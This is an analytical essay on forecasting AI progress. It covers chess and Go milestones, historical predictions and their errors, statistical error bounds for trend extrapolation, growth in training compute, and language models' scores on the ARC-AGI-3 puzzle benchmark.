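They found statistically significant evidence that testing affects progress (p = 0.004), but considered it weaker than they would like. Contributors may also run more tests when an idea looks promising, in which case progress would cause effort as well as result from it. Because a Fishtest test consists of computers playing games, the study's measure of research effort is largely a measure of compute. Faster hardware helps Stockfish's programmers find improvements that a swap experiment would count as software.

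### Improvements that need large computers

Christiano's question about adaptation arises on a larger scale in recent work on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

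In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of that saving by removing improvements from small models one at a time. The improvements they tested saved less than a factor of 10 altogether. Even with published estimates for other improvements included, the total was still less than a factor of 100.

Most of the missing saving appeared in experiments that varied the amount of compute. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, the trend gives a saving of about 350-fold. In this reconstruction, the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing network size against the amount of text account for 88% of the gains,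 measured on a logarithmic scale. At small budgets, the total saving might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years. The 2023 estimates are a long extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, so small errors in the measured slopes could make them far off.

Other recent work suggests the same, though not conclusively. In the small-scale tests of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), improvements that depend on large amounts of compute either did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) allows that software may improve faster at larger scales, but assumes a single rate because there is too little data to test this. In a modest parallel from chess, Hippke found that the neural-network engine Leela Chess Zero needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000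 on a 1990s processor.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of software progress also depends on which old program is used as the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger models that all use the same improved Transformer, so that only compute grows. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who added such a software trend to a hardware trend, as if the two were independent, would badly overestimate progress if compute stopped growing, because the software gains would stop too.

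## Forecasts of when machines would win, and how they came out

Forecasters had a few ratings, a sense of how fast computers were improving, and an opinion about how hard the game was, but they couldn't cleanly separate the gains due to hardware from those due to programming. Some extrapolated the ratings, and others estimated how long the remaining work would take. Enough forecasts with dates survive to compare the two methods, but too few to show which is better.

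### Ten years that took forty

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, made the best-known chess forecast in a 1957 lecture. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Simon, who gave the talk, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". He cited the speed of recent research, which had produced one program that could prove theorems, another that played a fair game of checkers, and several that could handle the rudiments of chess. His forecast was a judgment, since he had no series of chess ratings to extend.

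Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) write in *Deep Blue System Overview* that the best program in 1966, a year before Simon and Newell's deadline, played like a weak amateur. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 30 years after the deadline. Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in his exchange of letters with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

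Kasparov made the opposite mistake. At a press conference in January 1988 he said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) is the builders' account.

### The Deep Blue team's planning rule

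Deep Thought's builders did have a trend to extend. They took the usual figure of about 200 rating points for each extra ply, and an extra ply needed about six times the speed. So

rating gain = 200 × log₆(new speed / old speed),

or about 257 points for ten times the speed. (The 200 points are sometimes attached to a tenfold increase, but in the team's own papers they belong to a sixfold one.) In 1995 the team also put the gain at "close to 100" points per doubling. That is a looser version, since 200 points per ply works out at 77 per doubling.

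A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) shows chess programs' ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they examined grew ten-millionfold. That is roughly 270 points for each tenfold increase, though some of the gain came from better programming.

In 1990, Deep Thought examined 750,000 chess positions a second. Three of its builders had joined IBM to work on a successor that would examine a billion a second, about 1,300 times as many. They expected this speed to let it search four plies deeper and to add 800 points to Deep Thought's rating, for a total of 3400, which was 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought the machine would beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

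The win came in 1997, five years later than forecast, and much of the error came from the engineering schedule. The team had designed Deep Thought's chip in about six months, but the new one took over three years. Even in 1997 Deep Blue sustained only 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. A forecaster who relied on the rule would still have got the date wrong if they also relied on the hardware's planned delivery date.

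The team's forecast also depended on a judgment about which evidence to trust. In Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle, the gains from deeper search tapered off seriously beyond eight plies. Hsu and his colleagues set that result aside because later machines, including Deep Thought, played better than Belle's curve predicted for their speed. They suggested that Belle had not been optimized for deep search, and that deeper searchers might need different chess knowledge. These guesses are reasonable, but a team that had believed in the tapering would have forecast a later date.

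The team did not fully believe its own figure either. In a post to an online discussion group, *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, Alliot (1990) translated a French commentator's objection. The commentator asked why the article mentioned only a serious challenge to the champion, when a machine rated 3400 should beat a 2800 player by about 24 to 1 in a 25-game match. Hsu replied that the 3400 was "simple minded extrapolation" and that he and his colleagues had reservations about it.

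The Deep Thought team applied the rule more cautiously when estimating the speed they would need. Kasparov was about 350 points above Deep Thought when they played in 1989, and the team thought his study of the machine's games might be worth another 200. To make up 550 points, they needed three more plies, which meant 6³ = 216 times the speed, or about 150 million positions a second.

This forecast was very close. At 200 million positions a second, the same arithmetic gives Deep Blue a lead of about 80 rating points over a well-prepared Kasparov, or an expected 3.7 points out of six. Deep Blue scored 3.5. But the allowance for preparation was a guess, and without it the expected score would have been about five. The rule also counts only speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, writes that the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed for the 1997 machine, because Kasparov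 had found Deep Blue's weaknesses in 1996 and won the last two games of that match easily.

### Go: anything from four years to a hundred

After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". The reporter recalled the conversation in The New York Times' *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Hut's estimate was very long given the pace of improvement that Grace later measured, which was one stone a year.

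In 2007 Hsu predicted that a top-level Go program was about ten years away. insideHPC's *Honestly, is nothing sacred?* (2007) quotes his "gut feeling" that a machine searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. His date was almost exactly right, but AlphaGo relied on neural networks rather than search at that speed.

Around 2011, two people who saw the same progress in Go programs made different forecasts. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years. A member of a Go forum found the progress stunning and, in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away.

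In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told Wired that a program might need ten years to win at Go without a handicap, but that he didn't like making predictions. When DeepMind's result came out, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) and the Nature paper both said the win had been expected to take another ten years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind such claims. In 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take, and Bowling said five years at most.

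Brundage made his own projection just before the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo at two seconds a move on different numbers of GPUs. He extended that curve to about five minutes a move, or 150 times the computation, and got a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level. Beyond 8 GPUs, AlphaGo had gained 55 points per doubling. At that rate, about seven doublings would add 400 points to the largest version's 3168, which is nearly the same result.

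AlphaGo won 4–1, and DeepMind later rated that version at about 3700 Elo. But the team had also improved the program since October, so the match didn't test the curve by itself. Brundage knew this, and his confidence in AlphaGo rested partly on how confident DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, seemed. Brundage made only a modest case for the projection, arguing that a naive model is often better than no model.

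### Why Yamashita came close

Zen, one of the strongest Go programs of the time, gained an average of 1.5 ranks a year between 2009 and 2011. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* lists its rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010 and 4 dan in 2011. Four more years at that rate would have taken it to a notional 10 dan, plausibly the level of the best professionals.

A forecaster who repeated the exercise at the start of 2015 would have found Zen at about 6 dan. It had gained only two ranks in the previous four years, and at that rate of half a rank a year, the remaining four ranks would have taken until 2023. Fitting the whole record since 2009 would have given late 2019. Brundage likewise thought that Yamashita would probably have adjusted his calculation if he had redone it during the slowdown, though he doubted that any such forecast would have been as long as ten years.

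So Yamashita's forecast was within a year of the actual date because two errors canceled out. Ordinary programs improved more slowly than his trend implied, and then AlphaGo jumped far ahead of them. Neither could have been predicted from the 2011 data. If he had kept updating his forecast, it would have become less accurate, and the updated trend would have given about the same date as Coulom's judgment.

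Most Go players who extended the same trend in a forum poll were too optimistic. In the poll, from the spring of 2012, 22 of 27 voters predicted that a program would consistently hold 7 dan on the KGS server within two years (*Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 2012). One player wrote in the same discussion that even two years would be a major slowdown. Zen's experimental version first reached 7 dan in January 2016, nearly four years after the poll, and nobody had voted for the option between three and five years.

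### The forecasts side by side

The table dates the fall of human champions to 1997 in chess and 2016 in Go.

| Forecaster | Method | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Judgment | Computer is chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Kasparov, 1988 | Judgment | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | 1988 | At least 11 years too late |
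| Deep Thought team, 1990 | Trend | Rating of 3400; champion beaten perhaps in 1992 | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Deep Blue team, 1995 | Trend plus a guess about preparation | Equal to Kasparov at 150 million positions a second | Narrow win at 200 million | No date given |
| Hut, 1997 | Judgment | Go falls in 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 81 years too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | Judgment | Go falls about 2017 | 2016 | 1 year too late |
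| Yamashita, 2011 | Trend | Go falls in 2015 | 2016 | 1 year too early |
| Forum member, about 2011 | Judgment | Go falls about 2021 | 2016 | 5 years too late |
| Forum poll, 2012 | Mostly trend | 7 dan on KGS by 2014 | Briefly, January 2016 | About 2 years too early |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgment | Go falls about 2024 | 2016 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgment | Superhuman Go by 2020 | 2016 | None |
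| Brundage, March 2016 | Trend | AlphaGo at about 3500, Lee Sedol's level | About 3700; won 4–1 | About 200 points too low |

The trend forecasts look much better when errors are measured in years. None missed by more than five years, while four of the seven judgments missed by eight or more. But people usually extended trends when the goal was already close, and a forecast made two years ahead has less room to go wrong than one made forty years ahead.

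Proportional errors give a fairer comparison. Simon and Newell predicted ten years for something that took forty, a factor of 4. The Deep Thought team predicted two years for something that took seven, a factor of 3.5. By that standard, the field's most famous failure of judgment was barely worse than a quantitative projection by the people building the machine. The best forecasts of each kind, Yamashita's and Hsu's of 2007, are also about equally good.

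The direction of the errors is more consistent. Every trend forecast that gave a date was too early, while the judgments that missed were too late, except Simon and Newell's. Extending a trend assumes that nothing will slow progress, and people who judge a hard problem by how far current programs fall short may underrate steady improvement. With so few cases, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

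### A small sample that people remembered

Nobody collected these forecasts before the outcomes were known. People still cite Hut's because it now looks absurd, and Yamashita's because it came close. Other programmers may have extended similar trend lines in 2011 and predicted 2013 or 2025, and nobody has had a reason to repeat those dates.

Coverage of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predictions based on the growth of computing power, shows how this selection works. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* cites his 1990 book's prediction that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998 as part of his proven track record, but the article appeared in 1999, when the forecast was already known to have come true. The standard for success can also be loose. A scorecard of his predictions in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* has a category for those "realized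 within just a few years", which would include the Deep Thought team's forecast of 1992.

The forecasts are not independent either. The accuracy of almost every Go forecast in the table depends on the date of one project. If DeepMind had reached the same point in 2020, Yamashita would have been off by five years and Coulom by only four, though their reasoning would have been the same. The chess forecasts depend on a second event, and the people who made the trend forecasts for chess also built the machine that determined whether they were right.

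### Beating a champion and being the stronger player

The size of each forecast's error also depends on what counts as winning. Hsu writes that a computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, but in blitz chess, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. The first win at normal tournament speed came 11 years later. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, lost 4½–1½ to a PC program in blitz and other shortened games, then beat the same program 1½–½ at normal speed.

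Matches also reward preparation, which ratings don't measure. In 1984 the International Master David Levy played Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was, and won 4–0 by steering toward positions it played badly. Hsu likewise says in his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, that Deep Thought was a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches.

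Deep Blue's one-point margin over six games doesn't establish that it was the stronger player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the point when machines overtook the best humans to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish rating list and the highest human rating was 2851. Those ratings come from different pools of players and aren't strictly comparable, but if the 2006 date is right, Simon and Newell's forecast was 39 years too early and the Deep Thought team's was 14 years too early.

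In Go, the choice of match shifts the date by fewer years, but it changes which forecast was right. Yamashita's forecast was exactly right if AlphaGo's 2015 win over Fan Hui counts, but two years too early if the standard is its 2017 win over Ke Jie.

### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison of extrapolation with judgment would first need a fixed milestone, such as a rating above the best human's over 50 games at tournament speed against leading players. Every January, a statistician would forecast the date using a rule written in advance, which would specify which ratings to use, how many years of them and what curve to fit. A panel, also chosen in advance, would give its own dates. Both would state a range as well as a single year, so that readers could tell a lucky guess from a well-founded one.

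The test would need many more than two games, and it should measure errors proportionally so that early forecasts don't automatically look worse. It also needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as always forecasting "ten years". That forecast would have been off by no more than a year in 2007 but by 30 years in 1957.

Testers could now apply the rule to old ratings, but they would have to guard against hindsight. A straight line from Moravec's rating of 800 for 1956 to the Deep Thought team's 2000 for the best program of 1979 reaches 2900, Kasparov's record on the team's scale, in 1996. That is close to when a machine did beat him, but nobody in 1979 knew how strong he would become. The starting point is also uncertain. AI Impacts couldn't find the source of Moravec's early ratings, and another chart it reproduces puts a machine at over 1000 in about 1950. Starting the line from 1000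 in that year moves the answer to 2005.

A good test would also separate the inputs from their effects. Brundage wanted regular forecasts of how strong programs would be at different levels of effort, data and hardware. On such a test, the Deep Blue team would score well for using its rule to predict what a given speed would achieve, but badly for predicting when it would reach that speed.

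## How far a few data points can be projected

A range of dates is more useful than a single year only if it is as wide as the usual errors in such forecasts. If something is measured every year, a forecaster can estimate those errors from the past measurements. They depend mostly on how much the yearly gain varies, how many years the measurements cover and how far ahead the forecast is.

### A trend made of random steps

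Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the errors for technologies that get cheaper over time. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Elo ratings suit this model because they are already logarithms. For chess, y is the best program's rating and μ is the average yearly gain.

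The more familiar method is to draw a straight line through all the points and treat every departure from it as temporary. The two methods give different forecasts after a surprise. When the top rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose 303 points in 2008, a straight-line forecast would have had later ratings return to the line, while a random-walk forecast would have added the usual yearly gain to the new, higher rating. The straight line did better here. Adding 50 points a year to the 2007 rating gives 3235 for 2013, and the leader that year actually had 3241.

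To estimate the drift, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes. All the ratings in between cancel out, which leaves

estimated drift = (latest value − value m years earlier) / m.

Only the first and last points count. The forecast for τ years ahead is then the latest value plus τ times the estimated drift, and it can go wrong in two ways. Each future year brings another shock, so if the shocks have a standard deviation of σ, they add τσ² to the variance of the error. The drift estimate also has a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together,

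error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

A longer record does not remove the first term. The second term is larger than the first whenever the forecast period is longer than the record. More frequent measurements improve the estimate of σ but otherwise help little, because two years of monthly ratings have the same first and last points as two years of yearly ones.

### An example in rating points

Suppose the best chess program gains 50 points a year on average, with a yearly scatter σ of 40. Ten years ahead, the standard error is

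40 × √(10 + 100/10) ≈ 179 points

with ten yearly changes, which is 3.6 years of ordinary progress. With only two yearly changes it is

40 × √(10 + 100/2) ≈ 310 points,

or 6.2 years. Dividing by 50 understates the trouble with the short record, because the 50 is itself uncertain. Two changes determine the drift only to within about 28 points a year, so the true figure could easily be 22 or 78. A rise of 500 points would take 23 years at the lower rate and a little over six at the higher one.

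This calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows the scatter. Estimating it from the same few years multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which raises its square root from 179 points to 203. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error is infinite. Farmer and Lafond therefore replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which allows for more large errors when the sample is small. If two changes gave a scatter of 40, the 95% range ten years ahead would extend almost 4,000 points in each direction, about twice the rise in the top SSDF rating over 39 years.

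The SSDF list gives a real value for σ. Its year-end leader rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 in 2023, when the list closed, an average of 50 points a year. The yearly gains had a standard deviation of 62 points, or 46 without the 2008 jump. The figures leave out 1994, for which the record has no leader. With σ at 62, the standard errors in the example grow to 278 points for the longer record and 481 for the shorter one, or 5.6 and 9.6 years of progress.

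The list is also long enough to test forecasts on past data. Using ten years of ratings to predict the rating ten years later gives 18 forecasts, with a typical error (root mean square) of 193 points, or nearly four years of progress. Using only two years of ratings to predict equally far ahead gives 26 forecasts, with a typical error of 442 points. These errors are somewhat smaller than the formula gives, partly because a very good year on this list was usually followed by a poor one. However, the forecasts overlap heavily, so they amount to only a few independent tests.

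| Forecast made at the end of | Years of record used | Yearly gain | Forecast for ten years later | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 10 | 52 | 3452 | 3406 |
| 2008 | 10 | 78 | 4016 | 3502 |
| 2008 | 2 | 168 | 4918 | 3502 |
| 2010 | 2 | −6 | 3172 | 3573 |

A forecaster using ten years of data at the end of 2007 would have been off by about one year of progress. A forecaster applying the same rule at the end of 2008 would have been off by ten years, because the leap was then the last data point.

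### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. From every possible starting year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six latest yearly costs, which give five year-to-year changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with time much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond got a good match by assuming that shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. (Chess leaders on the SSDF list show no such persistence.) They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress was slightly slower than forecast. Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, as expected if each technology keeps roughly the same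 rate of improvement. INET Oxford's *Forecasting technological progress*, a later summary from the institute where both men worked, likewise describes the rates of improvement in many technologies as persistent enough to use for forecasting.

The test probably makes forecasting look slightly easier than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, that had not clearly improved over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of a record cannot know which technologies will keep improving.

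A trend can be extended further when the scatter is small relative to the drift. The table shows the results of the simple formula for a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes. For the three technologies, the rates are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of cost, so a rate of 0.10 means that cost falls by about 10% a year.

| Series | Yearly improvement | Yearly scatter | Standard error in years of progress |
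|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2.6 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 5.4 |
| Top SSDF chess rating | 50 points | 62 points | 6.8 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 8.2 |

Technologies that improve faster generally scatter more around their trend, but transistors scatter less than their speed of improvement would suggest. This helps explain how Moore correctly projected five data points ten years ahead, although he counted components rather than prices. Chess ratings are much noisier relative to their trend, so his success is a poor guide to how far five years of engine ratings can be projected.

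A forecast is uncertain even when it rests on a long, steady record. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper every year, and Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes. They still estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Drawing a line through famous victories

Unlike a rating list, a list of famous victories doesn't measure the same thing every year. One can still plot the year in which programs beat top humans against the size of the game and extend the line to harder games. The sizes below are the usual rough counts of possible positions or decision points. For StarCraft, a real-time war game, the figure counts only the ways of placing 400 units on a 128-by-128-square map.

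| Game | Rough size | Event | Year | Powers of ten per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 10^20 | Chinook takes the world title after the human champion withdraws | 1994 | |
| Chess | 10^44 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 8 |
| Go | 10^170 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | 2016 | 6.6 |
| Two-player no-limit poker | 10^161 | Libratus beats four professionals | 2017 | −9 |
| StarCraft | 10^1685 | AlphaStar reaches the top league | 2019 | 762 |

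The first three games lie close to a straight line. In 2016 a forecaster could have concluded from this that programs would keep mastering games about ten million times larger every year. Extending the line from chess through Go gives a date of about 2245 for mastering StarCraft. AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, although that is a lower standard than beating the world champion.

The slope also depends on which victories the forecaster picks. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost that match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Another defensible pair of dates is 2006 for chess, when the top program's rating passed the best human's, and 2017 for Go, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. With those dates, the slope is 11.5 powers of ten a year instead of 6.6, and the forecast for StarCraft moves to about 2149.

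Much of the trouble is that people choose these milestones after programs have reached them. This leaves out games that programs still lose and games that nobody has tried to teach a computer. Beating the human champion is also an arbitrary threshold, because champions of a game with millions of serious players are probably closer to perfect play than champions of an obscure one.

A game's size is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Two-player poker with fixed bets has about 10^14 decision points, fewer than checkers has positions, yet researchers solved checkers in 2007 and essentially solved this form of poker only in 2015. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a good program has to bluff and can't just search for the best move in a known position. The dates also depend on how much effort researchers put into each game. If DeepMind had begun with StarCraft and taken up Go later,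 the milestones might have come in a different order.

### How long it takes to pass the human range

Measuring how long programs took to go from beginner to better than any human avoids some of these problems, because it uses two dates for the same game. AI Impacts estimates that this took about 49 years in chess, from a program rated around 800 in 1957 to Rybka in 2006, and more than 30 years in Go, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

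The end date for Go has to be inferred, because AlphaGo's three-game match against Ke Jie in May 2017 was too short to prove that it was the stronger player. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, which corresponds to a lead of about 363 rating points. The October version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the May version was more than 363 points weaker than him, which is very unlikely because it had won its match against him.

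Two games are a tiny sample, so the two times are only weak evidence that AI needs three to five decades to cross the human range. The answer also changes with the starting point. Chess programs took about 13 years to get from a rating of 2200, which AI Impacts' source calls professional level, to above the best human. Go programs took about two years to get from the level of the best amateurs to that of the best professionals. A forecaster could therefore cite games to support either a slow crossing of 49 years or a quick one of two.

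### The doubling that ended with AlphaGo Zero

Doubling is much easier to see in the compute used to train AI systems than in playing strength. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew more than 300,000-fold from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, whereas Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given only a factor of 7. The original version, preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law, which would have given a factor of 12.

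Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called this growth "astoundingly fast" and pointed out that experiments would soon become unaffordable if it continued. Growth did not continue at that rate. GPT-3, the language model with the largest training run of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas a doubling every 3.4 months would have meant more than 500 times as much.

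The last data point is AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the compute. If AlphaGo Zero had needed only that much, compute would have grown about 37,500-fold since AlexNet, doubling every four months instead of every 3.4. Over five more years, this small difference would reduce the projected growth from about 200,000-fold to about 33,000-fold.

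The current rate is slower than the one OpenAI found. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Earlier work by the institute's researchers covered more systems than OpenAI's and included later years. A single trend line fitted to their data up to the end of 2017 gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Fitted to the data from 2012 to early 2022, it gives 5.7 months.

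The researchers also fitted the trend with and without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor, AlphaGo Master. In the fit to all the systems, including these two hardly changed the central estimate of the slope but made it much less certain. In the fit to only those systems that had set a record for compute, including them greatly changed the upper end of the plausible range for the slope and made the line fit much worse. A few extreme systems affect the slope more in a short list of records than among dozens of ordinary systems. One of the researchers was inclined to regard both AlphaGo systems as off the trend.

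The present rate may not last either. Part of the growth came from training runs getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. It expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, after which extending them further would no longer make economic sense. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold growth a year would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by training on more chips.

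### What to check before extending a line

A forecaster has to choose a scale before extending a trend, because the scale determines which trends appear as straight lines. At the end of 2004, a forecaster could have described the previous 20 years of SSDF ratings as a rise of 58 points a year or as growth of 2.7% a year. Extended to 2023, the first trend gives a rating of 3911 and the second gives 4679, while the actual rating was 3586. The forecaster could have ruled out the second description beforehand on theoretical grounds, since percentage growth is meaningless on a scale without a natural zero.

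Many trends change substantially when the start date is moved, which is easy to test. The top SSDF rating rose by 41 points a year from 2007 to 2023, but by only 23 points a year from 2008 to 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. A trend line that began before the surge would be steeper. If moving the start date by a year changes the growth rate this much, a forecaster should report both rates.

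Forecasters should calculate the trend both with and without an outlier, and they need a better reason for removing one than inconvenience. The SSDF's new computer justifies subtracting about 120 points from the 2008 jump, but the rest of the jump came from a better program. Even an outlier that distorts the slope helps show how large future shocks could be. Leaving out 2008 entirely reduces the estimated scatter from 62 points to 46 and makes every forecast look more certain than it is.

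It also helps to fit another curve, such as one that levels off, or to predict progress from something other than the date. One popular alternative for technology is Wright's law, which relates a product's cost to the total number made so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from Wright's law with those from a generalized Moore's law and found that the two methods mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. If both give the same date, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

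The remaining step is to state an interval, which can be wide. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year for the growth of training compute. Over five years, that range compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold growth, even if the true rate never changes.

Chess ratings have the same problem. In the ten years to the end of 2023, the top SSDF rating rose by an average of 34.5 points a year, with a scatter of 28 points in the yearly gains. At that rate it would reach 4000 at the end of 2035. Farmer and Lafond's simple formula, with Student's t distribution, gives a 95% range for the rating at each date, and that range includes 4000 from early 2030 until 2059. These dates extend much further after 2035 than before it because a slightly lower yearly gain would delay reaching 4000 by many years.

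## General-purpose AI models playing games

The SSDF list could run for 39 years because its testers kept measuring the same ability in much the same way. General-purpose AI models, which people mostly use for writing, programming and answering questions, now play games too. Records of how well they play cover only months, and testers often change the conditions.

A chess engine receives the exact position and searches only legal moves. A general-purpose model, which was not built for the game, receives the position as text or an image and replies in text, so it can misread the board or choose an illegal move. It also depends on a harness, the software that describes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play remains in the model's input. A higher score may therefore come from a better model or a better harness.

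### Puzzle games without instructions

The best-documented test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played with a few keys and mouse clicks on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colors. Players get no instructions, so they must learn by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The foundation published 25 of the easier games and kept 110 private, half of them to test companies' models.

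For each level that a model finishes,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

The human figure is roughly the median among testers who finished the level, and a cap limits the credit for doing better than that. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. To save money, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions.

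These rules make scores rise abruptly. A model that needs six times as many actions as a human on every level scores zero. With four times as many it scores 6.25%, and with twice as many it scores 25%.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs of the public games that the average human tester scored only 48%.

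### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper. Claude Opus 4.8 raised the record to 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

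From March to July the record grew 60-fold, doubling about every three weeks. The next doubling took six weeks, and one more would put the score at 125%. A percentage cannot double for ever, so a forecaster needs a scale without a ceiling. As with Elo ratings, one option is to convert the score p into odds and take the logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale, progress looks steady only if the June record is left out. The scores for March, July and September are −5.3, −0.8 and +0.5, so the record rose by about 1.1 a month over the first four months and about 1.0 a month over the next six weeks. At either rate, the odds double roughly every three weeks.

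| 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds | Rise per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | −5.3 | |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 | 0.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | −0.8 | 1.9 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | +0.5 | 1.0 |

The score reached 30% in less than eight weeks, while a forecaster who extended the trend in June would have expected that around the end of the year.

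The early scores are also extremely noisy. In 55 games of five levels each, finishing one more opening level as efficiently as a human adds 0.12 percentage points. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, both lower than the older Opus 4.6's score. The difference between 0.18% and 0.50% amounts to fewer than three opening levels, but in log-odds it equals a month of progress at the later rate.

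The last step in the table depends on the reasoning effort setting. The foundation had time to test Opus 5 only at "high", while Astra scored 62.7% at "max". Astra scored 54.8% at "high", and using that score would cut the final monthly rate from 1.0 to about 0.8. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because the two companies may define "high" differently.

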